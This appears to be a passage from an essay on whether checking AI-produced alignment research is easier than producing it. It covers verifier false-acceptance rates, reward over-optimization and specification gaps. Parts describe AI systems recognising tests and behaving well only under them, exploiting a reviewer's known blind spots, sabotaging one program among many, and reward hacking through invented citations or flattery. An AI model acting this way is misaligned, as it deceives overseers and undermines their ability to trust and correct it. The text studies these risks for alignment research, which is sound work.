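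A finished feature is easier to check than a single step in a colleague's plan, because the reviewer can state what the feature should do without knowing how the author built it. The step makes sense only as part of the plan, and the feature is worth having only if it suits the project. To judge either, the reviewer has to learn the plan or the project, which is much of the work of making the choice. In research, an experiment may be flawless and still not be worth running, because another group has already settled the question or because nothing depends on the answer. Bowkis and colleagues list steering a body of research among the tasks that are hard to supervise for this reason, since somebody has to judge whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the directions together cover enough ground.

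Another reader replied that such cases are the exception, and that people can usually verify a piece of work locally without carrying out the whole plan. How often this is true depends on how the people who assign the work divide it up and how long the reviewer stays. A manager who spends a month learning a project can judge the next twenty features quickly, while an outside reviewer has to do the same learning to judge just one.

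Large organisations are the main test of whether people can direct work they could not do themselves. Wentworth thinks they are mostly dysfunctional and expects Christiano to think they are reasonably efficient. Shah wrote that large bureaucracies have obvious problems but often do better than small organisations. This is some evidence that imperfect checking is good enough for a lot of work. It is weaker evidence about strategy, since a large company can do well through its size or an old patent even if its managers choose badly.

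### Ruling out every flaw

A programmer can stick to techniques they understand, but anyone who checks another person's program has to understand whatever techniques that person used. The halting example is an extreme case of this. Wentworth applied the same point to Christiano's everyday cases in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review if missing an error meant a death sentence.

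Christiano answered that if including an error in a paper meant a death sentence, nobody would be competent to write papers either. That is a fair reply, because a comparison between checking and producing has to hold both to the same standard. He agreed that investigators miss a lot of fraud, but they still have a meaningful chance of catching any particular case, and he thinks that is all AI delegation needs. That chance would be enough where developers can withdraw a system once they have caught it and repair the damage, but not where a single missed case does lasting harm.

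He conceded that verifying that arbitrary software is secure is much harder than writing secure software. He attributed this almost entirely to an imbalance of effort, because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while a defender has to search everywhere. But he argued that people can also delegate the search to an AI system, and then need only confirm the vulnerabilities it reports. He asked Wentworth for a program with a vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out.

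Mathematics has a famous example of the pattern Christiano described. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood found a map on which Kempe's method breaks down. The flaw took eleven years to find, but other mathematicians could then confirm it by working through Heawood's map.

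Wentworth repeated that people would not notice such cases even if they were common, and added that he would have trouble recognising one even if somebody showed it to him. As indirect evidence, he cited jury trials, which he called notoriously unreliable. He inferred that a lawyer must sometimes point out a real flaw in the other side's case that the average juror cannot verify. A third participant doubted this inference, because juries could also go wrong if the court explained the criteria badly or if jurors ignored them.

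In his last comment, Christiano said that verification comes in degrees, and that it didn't matter whether some flaw existed that nobody could ever notice. People can look for, or try to build, examples of flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to recognise, or that only an expert can assess. He thought the question was whether a slightly superhuman AI could find such examples, and he suggested looking in fields where the truth eventually comes out, such as software. He left Wentworth the last word, and the exchange ended there.

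Each was partly right. If people look hard and find many flaws that take an hour to recognise, a few that take ten and almost none that take a hundred, they can reasonably expect few that take a thousand. Software testers use a similar method to estimate how many bugs they have missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 bugs in a program and another, working separately, finds 15, of which ten are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's bugs, so the second reviewer's 15 are probably about half of all the bugs in the program. That suggests a total of about 30, of which the two have found 25. But this works only if the remaining bugs resemble the ones they found. The estimate leaves out any bug that neither reviewer could ever recognise, which is Wentworth's point.

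The obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano found in 2020 come close to what Christiano asked for. The honest debater could not point to the flaw in these arguments, so the judge had no specific claim to confirm.

### Strategy

A business plan or research strategy has all these difficulties and some of its own. Its results arrive late and depend on luck as well as skill, and the situation it addresses happens only once.

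One of Wentworth's readers could think of few technical research tasks that take months or years to verify, and gave code and proofs as examples of work that can be checked quickly. A hardware and software engineer with 45 years of experience replied with a list of ideas that looked good until people built them, including zeppelins, supersonic passenger aircraft and hydrogenated vegetable oil. Their problems sometimes took decades to discover. The first reader answered that solving alignment might turn out to be mostly mathematics, and would happily oversee a team of AI systems working on the Riemann hypothesis. The engineer hoped alignment would be mostly mathematics, but said designs hardly ever behave as expected in the real world.

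Good interim results can also mislead. Another reader pointed to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which professional investors thought an excellent investment until it collapsed in 2022. Its years of growth gave investors little evidence about whether it would survive customers asking for their money back.

A strategic decision happens once, so nobody sees what the alternative would have brought. If a retailer opens forty shops in Spain and loses money, its directors still don't know whether Portugal would have been worse. Luck also makes results harder to interpret. Suppose that a good strategist's decisions succeed 60% of the time and a poor one's 40%, and that an employer starts out thinking either equally likely. One success raises the probability that the strategist is good from 50% to 60%. To reach 95%, successes have to outnumber failures by eight, since each net success multiplies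 the odds by 1.5, and 1.5^8 is about 26. Judging the strategist good or poor with that much confidence takes about 37 decisions on average, or 37 years at one major decision a year.

Waiting makes work easier to check when the goal is clear. A client can put off paying a consultant until the profits arrive, and a memo that predicts next year's sales is easier to judge in a year than one that predicts nothing. Carlsmith uses business strategy as an example of work that people can eventually evaluate by a number, such as profit. But he points out that training AI systems on such results is slow and that examples are scarce. The delay is a much bigger problem when people need to know beforehand whether a plan will work than when a company can recover from several mistakes.

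The person who draws up the strategy faces the same delays. A chief executive who wrote the plan doesn't know any better than the board whether it will work. But a plausible plan takes an afternoon to write, and an AI system can write fifty in that time, so the effort needed to write a plan is a poor guide to the effort needed to write a good one.

### Numbers, experiments and arguments

Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In some areas they have a number to improve, such as how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Much capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more capable, works this way. In what he calls normal science, researchers have to judge whether an experiment was sound, what its results mean and what to try next. These questions are fuzzier, but he thinks people have a strong record of answering them, because they can run more experiments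 and because mathematics and formal logic help with some of the work. Progress is harder where these aids are weak. Neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, economists often can't run controlled experiments, and theoretical physicists struggle to settle disputes that yield no testable predictions.

He calls the remaining area conceptual research, which includes philosophy, forecasting the distant future and some political debate. People think about a question, argue and come to a view, but no result shows who was right. He thinks human judgement provides some signal here, but disagreements last much longer than in the sciences.

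Alignment research includes work of all these sorts. Some of it aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on its tests. He thinks experiments on how models behave are like normal science, about as hard to evaluate as biology or physics. Conceptual work includes describing possible threats, setting overall strategy and writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use. One of his examples is the 2018 proposal for AI safety via debate, which rested mostly on argument and theory, with one small experiment on images of digits. Models have since become good enough for researchers to test debates in words, so a question can become easier to check as technology improves.

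Some people argue that if humans could ever solve alignment unaided, they must be able to recognise a solution, including one produced by an AI system. Carlsmith replies that people judge research partly by how it was produced, and that they usually have good evidence that a colleague was trying to do honest work. They may lack that evidence for an AI system, and would then have to rely on the text itself. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it is unclear whose standard an automated researcher should meet.

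Carlsmith is still fairly optimistic. He would automate the experimental work first, then use it to improve methods for evaluating the conceptual work, for example by running large numbers of tests of debate. He is cautiously hopeful that building an AI researcher as good as the best humans won't require major conceptual advances. The weak point, which he acknowledges, is the transfer from experimental to conceptual work, since testing an evaluation method requires questions with known answers, and conceptual questions don't have them. He also says that any safety case is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine the evidence into one estimate of risk.

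### When human judgement is biased

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute sort tasks by how far people can trust their own judgement of them. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks, such as spotting a bus, are easy to supervise. On hard-to-supervise ones, human judgement is systematically flawed.

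Adding reviewers helps much less when their errors are systematic. If eleven reviewers are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority of them will be right 92% of the time. If all eleven share a false belief, they will agree on the wrong answer, and a hundred more reviewers with the same training won't help. Bowkis and colleagues cite the nineteenth-century physicists who widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea after Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905. Physicists corrected the mistake because they could test it, while fields whose hypotheses are harder to test, such as psychology, correct themselves less well.

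Bowkis and colleagues describe two hard-to-check tasks in alignment besides steering research. Researchers can't safely observe whether a very capable AI system would cause a disaster, so they measure something else, such as its honesty in tests, and have to judge how much they can infer from that about the risk. They also have to combine many results that may be wrong for the same reason.

Suppose five different tests would each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000. But suppose there is a 5% chance that the model can recognise any test and behaves well in all of them. Then the chance that all five miss it is at least 5%, which is 5,000 times higher. A reviewer could read all five studies, find no errors, and still reach a badly wrong conclusion by multiplying the miss rates as if they were independent.

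Research may be even harder to check when AIs do it. Copies of one model share the same training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. They may also make mistakes that no human would, and that reviewers therefore don't look for. For example, an AI testing whether a model secretly pursues its own goals might save the test in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

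A document on company culture is hard to judge by reading, but its effects may eventually appear in the company's profits. For some other tasks, the best test is too dangerous to run. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the same institute's alignment team, calls these tasks "unsafe to verify". Direct tests tend to be informative but dangerous, while safe tests tend to be indirect. Giving a new drug to patients shows whether it is deadly but may kill them, while testing it in a dish is safe but may not predict what it does in the body. The direct test of whether a superintelligent system is aligned would be to release it, but a misaligned system might kill everyone.

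A task can also look uncheckable because nobody does it well yet. In *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a researcher asked twelve models released over three years to reproduce the same piece of research. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that there would have been nothing to grade. A task that is hard to verify now may therefore not always be. But a reproduction can be compared with the original, so this is weaker evidence about tasks that have no right answer.

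### Costly to check, or no easier than doing it

A fair comparison is between the effort of checking a piece of work and the effort of producing one known to be equally good. Carlsmith points out that human researchers have to evaluate their own work as they go. Several of the obstacles to checking therefore apply to producing as well. A retailer's directors can't tell in advance whether Spain is the right market, even if they chose it themselves instead of hiring a consultant. Wentworth would still not know what he valued in a refrigerator if he built one. Late outcomes, missing definitions, biased judgement and unsafe tests all make checking difficult or impossible, but they make it just as hard to produce work that anyone has good reason to trust. Hidden flaws in household goods can be found with enough effort, and finding a poor compressor takes days, whereas designing a better one takes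 years.

The effort of checking gets closer to the effort of producing when the producer learned something that the finished work doesn't contain. To be sure of the FoxO result, another laboratory has to repeat the experiment. If the original team spent three months on each of five ideas and only the last one worked, repeating the successful experiment takes a fifth of the time. If their first idea worked, repeating it takes as long as the original work did. Similarly, to check the choice of a feature, a reviewer new to the project has to learn most of what the person who chose it knew, although the reviewer can use that knowledge again for every later decision.

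Secure software is the clearest case in which checking takes more work than producing, and Wentworth and Christiano agree about it. The author can choose a simple design and avoid anything doubtful, while the reviewer has to consider everything the author might have done. This gap comes from the author's freedom to choose, so it narrows when the buyer limits that freedom, for instance by accepting only programs that come with a proof. Buyers of strategies and research agendas can also limit the form of what they receive, but nobody has found a form that makes a bad strategy or agenda obvious.

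## How reliable must a verifier be when answers are selected to pass it?

Anyone who checks open-ended work will pass some bad candidates. How much that matters depends on what share of the candidates were good.

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 candidate answers, of which 100 are good. A verifier that accepts 90% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones will accept 90 good answers and 90 bad ones, so half of the accepted answers are good. If only ten of the 1,000 are good, the same verifier accepts nine good answers and 99 bad ones, so only about 8% of the accepted answers are good.

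In general, let p be the share of candidates that are good, a the share of good candidates that the verifier accepts, and b the false acceptance rate. Of all the candidates, a fraction p·a are good and accepted, and a fraction (1 − p)·b are bad and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are good is therefore

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

With a at 0.9, the formula gives these shares:

| Share of candidates that are good (p) | Accepted answers that are good, b = 0.1 | Accepted answers that are good, b = 0.001 |
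|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 90% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 47% |

For nine in ten accepted answers to be good, the false acceptance rate b must be about a tenth of p, the share of candidates that are good. The rarer good answers are, the lower b must be, however fast the checking is. If one candidate in a million is good, and a verifier takes a second per candidate but passes 1% of the bad ones, only about one in 11,000 of the answers it accepts will be good. A test of whether an assignment satisfies a 3-SAT formula never passes a wrong one, so it works however rare the right answers are. Human judgement always has some false acceptance rate, and a very low one is hard to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that b is below 0.001, a reviewer would have to examine about 3,000 bad candidates and reject every one.

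Rejecting good answers does less harm than accepting bad ones. A verifier that accepts only 10% of good answers, instead of 90%, needs nine times as many candidates to find each good one, but a machine can supply them. Leike wrote in 2022 that "precision matters much more than recall". Precision is the share of accepted answers that are good, and recall is a, the share of good answers that are accepted. A stricter verifier improves precision only if it cuts b, the share of bad answers that are accepted, by a larger factor than a.

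Requiring an answer to pass several checks can lower b sharply if the checks are independent. With three such checks, a would fall from 0.9 to 0.73 and b from 0.1 to 0.001. If p were 0.01, 88% of accepted answers would be good. But as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out, repeated checks of one answer by the same verifier are not independent, so a second check helps most when it works differently from the first.

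### How many wrong ideas look right?

Nobody knows p for research proposals written by an AI system. One argument that it could be extremely small comes from the 2022 online discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike's plan for an automated alignment researcher. Wentworth objected that selecting strategies that look promising to a human reviewer will also select strategies that fool the reviewer. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it.

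A commenter illustrated the objection with numbers. There are 2^10,000 possible texts of 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters. Perhaps 2^1,000 of them are coherent English, 2^200 are alignment proposals that look promising to a reviewer, and 2^100 are proposals that would work. If so, only one promising proposal in 2^100, or about 10^30, would work. More selection for looking promising can't help, because all 2^200 already look promising. The system needs another 100 bits of selection for proposals that would work, where each bit halves the number of wrong proposals that remain. Wentworth similarly argued that each complicated requirement exponentially shrinks the number of ten-page documents that qualify, so proposals that look good and are good must be exponentially rarer than proposals that merely look good.

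This argument counts texts, but p depends on how likely the generator is to write each one. Suppose an encyclopedia article about a medieval king contains 30 dates, and readers would accept any of ten years for each. Then 10^30 versions of the article look right and only one is right, which is about the commenter's ratio. A historian who looks up the dates will still write the correct version. But that accuracy comes from the research, not from the readers' approval, and a writer rewarded only for their approval has no reason to do the research.

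Christiano replied that the counting argument applies equally to human authors. It would imply that when people try to write something that looks like good alignment work, almost all of it is persuasive but bad, which he called "kind of true and kind of not true". He thought people would get better estimates by imagining that they were delegating to sociopathic humans. Wentworth answered that people who write their own proposals can see how they reached them, so they can trust the process as well as the result. Authors who explain their thinking give readers some of the same assurance, because it is harder for a person to fake a whole line of thought than a conclusion. He expected this to work much less well for an AI system, because its thinking may be so unlike ours that it could more easily fake a line of reasoning people can follow than reason that way.

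Christiano mainly replied that the evaluator's skill matters. He agreed that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short. When the evaluation is long and includes well-informed critics who point out holes, he thought doing good work rapidly becomes easier than fooling the reviewer, depending on the kind of work. The claim that evaluation is no easier than generation until the evaluator is almost perfect seemed obviously wrong to him. Wentworth agreed that this was the crux of their disagreement, and they ended the discussion there.

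The acceptance formula partly supports both of them. Halving b always doubles the ratio of good to bad among accepted answers, so a better evaluator helps at every level of generator skill, as Christiano said. With p at 0.01, lowering b from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the share of good answers from 8% to 90%. With p at 10^−30, the same improvement raises it from about 10^−29 to 10^−27, which is still too small to be useful. So a good evaluator can make a mediocre generator useful, but not one that picks at random from everything persuasive.

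Another participant asked whether the 2^200 persuasive ideas would survive a week of study by a researcher such as Christiano, or only a quick look during training. The reply was that the number probably shrinks with time, from perhaps 2^300 in a training loop to 2^250 after Christiano has thought for a day, 2^200 after a month and 2^150 after five years. These are guesses, not based on data. But even after five years, only about one persuasive proposal in 10^15 would be correct, so on this view time alone doesn't solve the problem.

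Leike hoped that AI assistance would help people evaluate alignment proposals. He thought it unlikely that people could always tell good proposals from bad, or even avoid ever accepting a bad one, though he wasn't certain they would fail with the first useful systems. He was more optimistic about a weaker claim, that people with AI help are better at evaluating alignment proposals than at generating them. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he cited an experiment in which a model helped people find 50% more flaws than they found alone, on a task that wasn't hard for people.

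The value of finding 50% more flaws depends on how many the reviewer catches unaided. If each bad piece of work has one flaw and the reviewer catches 60% of flaws unaided, the help raises this to 90% and cuts b from 40% to 10%. If the reviewer catches only 10% unaided, the rate rises to 15% and b falls only from 90% to 85%. The help is therefore least useful on the hardest work, where unaided reviewers miss most flaws.

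Leike's fallback argument was about people failing to convince one another of good proposals. One commenter worried instead that convincing others would be too easy, and pointed to the history of philosophy and cryptography. People readily believe informal arguments with hidden flaws, and formal arguments can still have a specification gap. Even if people learned to distrust persuasive arguments and keep looking for flaws, they would still have to decide when to stop looking and run the system.

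Another participant replied that recognizing a good encryption system, or an attack on one, is clearly easier than inventing it, even though people often make mistakes. The commenter then gave the example of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher. Designing it may have taken only a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning which attacks a good cipher must resist, and nobody has proved it secure. Designers and reviewers both used that knowledge, so the example doesn't show that AES was harder to check than to design. It does show that false acceptance rates can stay high, without anyone knowing, until a field has discovered the main ways its designs fail, which alignment research may not have done yet.

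### Honest mistakes

The false acceptance rate also depends on who or what produced the bad candidates, so a verifier can be reliable on one author's answers and unreliable on another's.

One participant in the 2022 discussion observed that proposals written by people may contain honest mistakes but probably haven't been selected to look safe while being unsafe. A reviewer's record on similar work is therefore a fair guide to how many mistakes in human work will get through. But a false acceptance rate measured on human work may be much too low for work that a machine has optimized to pass.

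### Keeping whatever passes

Selection can make a verifier less reliable even when nobody is trying to fool it. A developer might ask a model for 1,000 answers and keep one that passes a test, or train the model on a judge's ratings. Both processes favour answers that pass or score highly, including wrong ones.

The simplest way to select an answer is to keep generating answers until one passes the verifier. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, found that drawing more samples produced correct answers to more problems. But for mathematics problems without an automatic checker, the usual methods of picking out the correct answers did poorly.

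Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on short programming problems. On their main benchmark, they had each model write at least 200 solutions per problem and accepted those that passed the benchmark's original unit tests, short automatic checks of a program's output. They then used a larger, hidden set of tests to check which accepted solutions were right. One problem was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution also converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

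Weaker models' accepted solutions were wrong more often. Some weaker models therefore couldn't match a single attempt by the stronger GPT-4o, however many times they tried. Resampling gives a model more chances to pass, but it doesn't change the proportion of its passing answers that are right. The effect came largely from problems with poor tests.

More attempts also made the accepted solutions worse on average, because the easy problems tend to get accepted answers first, leaving the hard ones for later attempts. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. A model tries 50 easy problems, getting each right 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, getting each right 1% of the time. After one attempt at each, the verifier has accepted answers to about 46 problems, and 41 of them are right. If the model keeps trying until it has an accepted answer to all 100 problems,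 only about 54 are right. The extra attempts add 13 right answers and 41 wrong ones.

Whether more attempts are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Stroebl and colleagues examined four models in detail. When a faulty program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best policy for all four was to stop after at most five attempts, even if computing was free. When the harm was great enough, it was better not to try at all. For some models, though, errors built up much more slowly, and when mistakes did little harm it was worth trying for longer.

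*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that the chance of ending up with a correct answer is at most N times b lower than with a verifier that accepts just as many good answers but no bad ones, where N is the number of attempts. For ten attempts, the drop is at most one percentage point when b is 0.001, but when b is 0.1 the bound is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. Much research on this method has assumed an accurate verifier, although *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that one rarely exists in practice. *T1* (2025) proves that, for a generator that is right half the time, choosing among two or more candidates succeeds more often when the verifier rejects more wrong answers.

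### Turning up the pressure

Many systems score every answer and keep the highest-scoring one, or train a model to earn high scores. How this affects true quality depends on the kind of mistakes the verifier makes.

Suppose answer quality and the judge's errors are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. Picking the answer with the highest score then achieves, on average, 71% of the improvement over a random pick that a perfect judge would achieve, whether there are ten candidates or 10,000. As the number of candidates grows, the winning score overstates the answer's quality by more, but the quality of the chosen answer still rises.

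Suppose instead that one answer in 1,000 is poor but contains something the judge always ranks first, such as an invented citation. The chance that the pool includes such an answer is 1% with ten candidates, 63% with 1,000, and nearly 100% with 8,000. As the pool grows, the true quality of the selected answer improves at first, then falls sharply as the pool becomes likely to include one of these answers.

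Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this rise and fall in 2023. They used a large "gold" model in place of human preferences and trained smaller judges on its choices. As they optimized harder against a judge, the gold model's ratings first rose in proportion to √K, where K measures how far the optimized system's answers have moved from the original system's. Later the ratings levelled off or fell. For choosing the best of N answers, K is roughly ln N − 1 when N is large. It is 1.4 for the best of ten and 8.0 for the best of 8,192, so even while ratings are still rising in proportion to √K, about 800 times as many candidates give only about 2.4 times the gain.

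Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much the peak rises when the judge is trained on more examples. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the judges had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the judges on 600 to 300,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. Each judge then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The peak was the highest gold rating reached at any amount of selection.

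That peak grew only as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest judge, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, while a straight line explained 57.1%. If the gain is proportional to √log M, 500 times as much feedback raises it by about 40%. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the comparison labels, though the fit was slightly worse.

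Aouad and colleagues' theory also implies that the safe amount of optimization, K, grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Optimizing beyond that amount risks making the answers worse. They leave human preferences and actual training runs to future work. The "true" quality in their experiment was a rating from another model, which also misses some flaws.

The problem also occurs in other set-ups. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes similar degradation in methods that train a model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate judge. The symptoms include longer answers, agreement with whatever the user believes, and invented reasoning. In the DeepMind debate experiment, too, the judge's ratings kept rising after the model's accuracy had started to fall.

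Leike had already written that any measure used to evaluate alignment research can be over-optimized, resulting in research that looks compelling but is fundamentally flawed. He added that optimizing such a measure can still be useful for a while. The experiments support both points, but the researchers could find where quality peaked only because they had a second, better measure of it. Someone who optimizes research proposals against reviewers' opinions has no such measure.

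One commenter in the 2022 discussion suggested avoiding the pressure by training a model to imitate human alignment research instead of rewarding it for proposals that reviewers like. Its errors would then resemble those of human researchers, and reviewers would be no easier to fool than they are now. The commenter thought this could still speed up research substantially. But developers would have to avoid generating thousands of imitations and keeping the most convincing, because that would bring the selection back.

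### An author who wants to deceive

Leike warned in the same essay that inputs built to deceive may be much harder to judge than others, though perhaps still easier to judge than to produce. Suppose a reviewer catches 99% of the faults that programmers introduce by accident. An author who knows which 1% the reviewer misses can use one of those every time, so that author's false acceptance rate is 100%. This author needs only one attempt, whereas blind selection needs many to find such a fault. The obfuscated arguments in the debate experiments showed that adding a second expert to look for flaws may not be enough.

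The share of accepted answers that are good is also a poor measure of safety in this case. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 programs, sabotages one and does excellent work on the rest. If the reviewer accepts them all, 99.9% of the accepted programs are good, but the sabotage has still succeeded. The system would also look trustworthy in any test of its average quality.

Reviewers can get a more relevant false acceptance rate by having skilled people or other AI systems plant flaws and counting how many get through. A more capable system may hide flaws in ways that none of these testers thought of, so the measured rate is a lower bound on the rate such a system could achieve.

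## Can open-ended work be made easier to check?

People can often make checking faster and more accurate by doing some of the work before there are any answers to check. Jason Wei made this point in his July 2025 essay on the asymmetry of verification. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it, because the checker has to add them again. With an answer key, the checker only has to compare two strings of digits. Test cases similarly speed up checking programs, since running a program on them is much quicker than reading it. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. A list of famous players is enough to check most answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but a checker would still have to look up an obscure one.

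Without an answer key, checking an answer can be nearly as hard as solving the problem. Yegon Kim argues in *Rethinking Verifiability* that this is true of competition mathematics, where a final answer alone doesn't show how it was derived.

Preparing a check saves time overall only if there are enough candidates to check. If the preparation takes W hours and cuts the time to check one candidate from V to v, the time saved equals the time spent after W/(V − v) candidates. A test suite that takes 20 hours to write and saves half an hour per candidate reaches that point after 40 candidates. A developer who trains a model on millions of attempts reaches it almost at once, but a board that chooses one strategy a year may never reach it.

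### Verifier's law

Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to check:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
- Speed: checking a solution takes seconds.
- Scale: the verifier can check many solutions at once.
- Low noise: the verdict closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: the verifier can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

From these he derives what he calls "verifier's law", which holds that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He reasons that a model learns through many small adjustments, each of which requires checking something the model has tried. His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest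 hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a fixed size. A computer can measure any proposed arrangement in a moment, and a smaller outer hexagon is always better, so the problem meets all five conditions.

Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of computing. In the 1980s, programmers could automate tasks they could specify as a fixed procedure, such as bookkeeping. Developers can now automate tasks whose results they can verify, because a model can practise them. To practise a task, the model must be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently, and receive an automatic reward for each. Karpathy thinks this explains why AI has progressed rapidly in mathematics and code but more slowly in creative and strategic work.

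Much of what has happened since fits the law. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an AI-generated solution, with a proof in Lean, to a question about fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. The algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis followed a month later, also with Lean proofs.

But a proof settling P versus NP would be just as easy to check in Lean, and nobody has found one. The law therefore doesn't predict when AI will solve a checkable problem. It is also hard to refute, because a defender can always say that an unsolved task may not be solvable.

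Alperen Keles, whose earlier writing on verification Wei recommends, uses factoring to argue that an easy check isn't enough, because checking a wrong guess at a number's factors doesn't show how wrong it was. Two attempts at a game or a program can be compared, so a model can learn from the difference. Keles concludes that the limit is "verifiable progress". Wei's fifth condition partly covers this, though he notes that most benchmarks don't meet it and that developers compensate by averaging over many problems. A model that solves three problems in ten can improve to four, but averaging doesn't help with a single hard problem that has a yes-or-no verdict.

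Wei also points out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks that researchers have proposed. But he says that tests that are hard to mark struggle to become popular, so this sample has the same bias that Wentworth saw in NP. The other half of Karpathy's claim, that AI lags in strategy, is also difficult to test, because nobody can measure the lag precisely without an agreed score for strategies.

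### A sorted list with nothing in it

The usual ways of making open-ended work checkable replace the task with a similar one that has a better check. The difference between the two tasks, called the specification gap, can be large even when the request is short.

Suppose a formal specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers requires only that no number in the output be smaller than the one before it. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) point out in *claimcheck* that a program can ignore its input, return an empty list and still meet this specification, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. A computer could even prove that the program meets the specification for every possible input.

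The test doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input. Requiring every number in the input to appear in the output, and vice versa, is still not enough, because a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and still pass. The test also has to count copies. If the list contains surnames instead of numbers, somebody has to decide whether "de Vries" belongs under D or V, because no theorem about sorting can settle that.

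Experts can miss gaps in a specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an automatic check showed that an empty list satisfied it.

### Tests and originals

A test suite turns "fix this bug" into "make these tests pass". In one study, four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to their three projects without knowing who had written each change. Most of the AI changes had passed automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed some human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Even after the researchers adjusted for this strictness, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some didn't fix the bug, some broke other code, and others were badly written. The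 models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each, without the feedback that a human contributor would get. Current models may do better, but the tests would still miss the same kinds of fault.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI found that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so those tests can fail a different solution that works equally well.

Developers seem to know that passing tests is not enough, and they are more cautious about changes made by AI. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed developers about changes that had passed a project's automatic checks. For a routine cleanup, 86.2% would accept a person's change without asking for more explanation, but only 73.6% would accept an AI system's. For documentation, the figures were 85.4% and 66.9%. The survey measured willingness to accept changes, so it doesn't show whether the extra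 caution catches more mistakes. Some extra caution is reasonable, since how often a test passes faulty code depends on who wrote the code.

When an original exists, comparison with it can be a much stronger check than a list of tests. Hobbyists who decompile old video games try to recreate the lost source code from the finished program. In matching decompilation, the strictest version, the new code must compile to exactly the same machine code as the original. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that decompiling a moderately sized game this way used to take several contributors years. AI has made it so easy that the website decomp.dev, which tracked the projects, announced its closure in October 2026.

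An exact match proves that the code behaves like the original, but not that people can read it or build on it. The site's administrator said that its progress counts had become "a hollow numbers game". People also raced to release barely functional versions of the games for other machines, where the strict check doesn't apply because there is no original to match. Most open-ended work can't be checked by comparison either, because a new design has no original.

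### Proofs that a computer checks

Some mathematical problems require finding an object that a computer can test directly, such as a graph with certain properties. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that most open problems instead require a proof of a general statement. A computer can also check solutions to many of these if the question is written as a formal statement in Lean, a proof assistant, and the task is to prove that statement or its negation.

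Someone still has to write the statement to be proved or disproved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI's benchmark, contains 68 conjectures from problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. For 50 of them, the team used statements that volunteers and researchers had already written for a public library. Epoch AI says that an AI system translated the other 18 and the mathematician Thomas Bloom reviewed each one. One problem asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Its answer is a number, which didn't fit the prove-or-disprove format, so the team replaced the problem with three conjectures, at most one of which can be true.

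An informal question can also have more than one reasonable formal version. In January 2026 an AI system called Aristotle produced a Lean proof for Erdős problem 728. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the proof settled one version of the problem, but it was unclear whether Erdős had meant that one. Two days later Aristotle proved another version, after a second AI system supplied an argument for it. Lean could be used to verify both proofs, but not to determine which one answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

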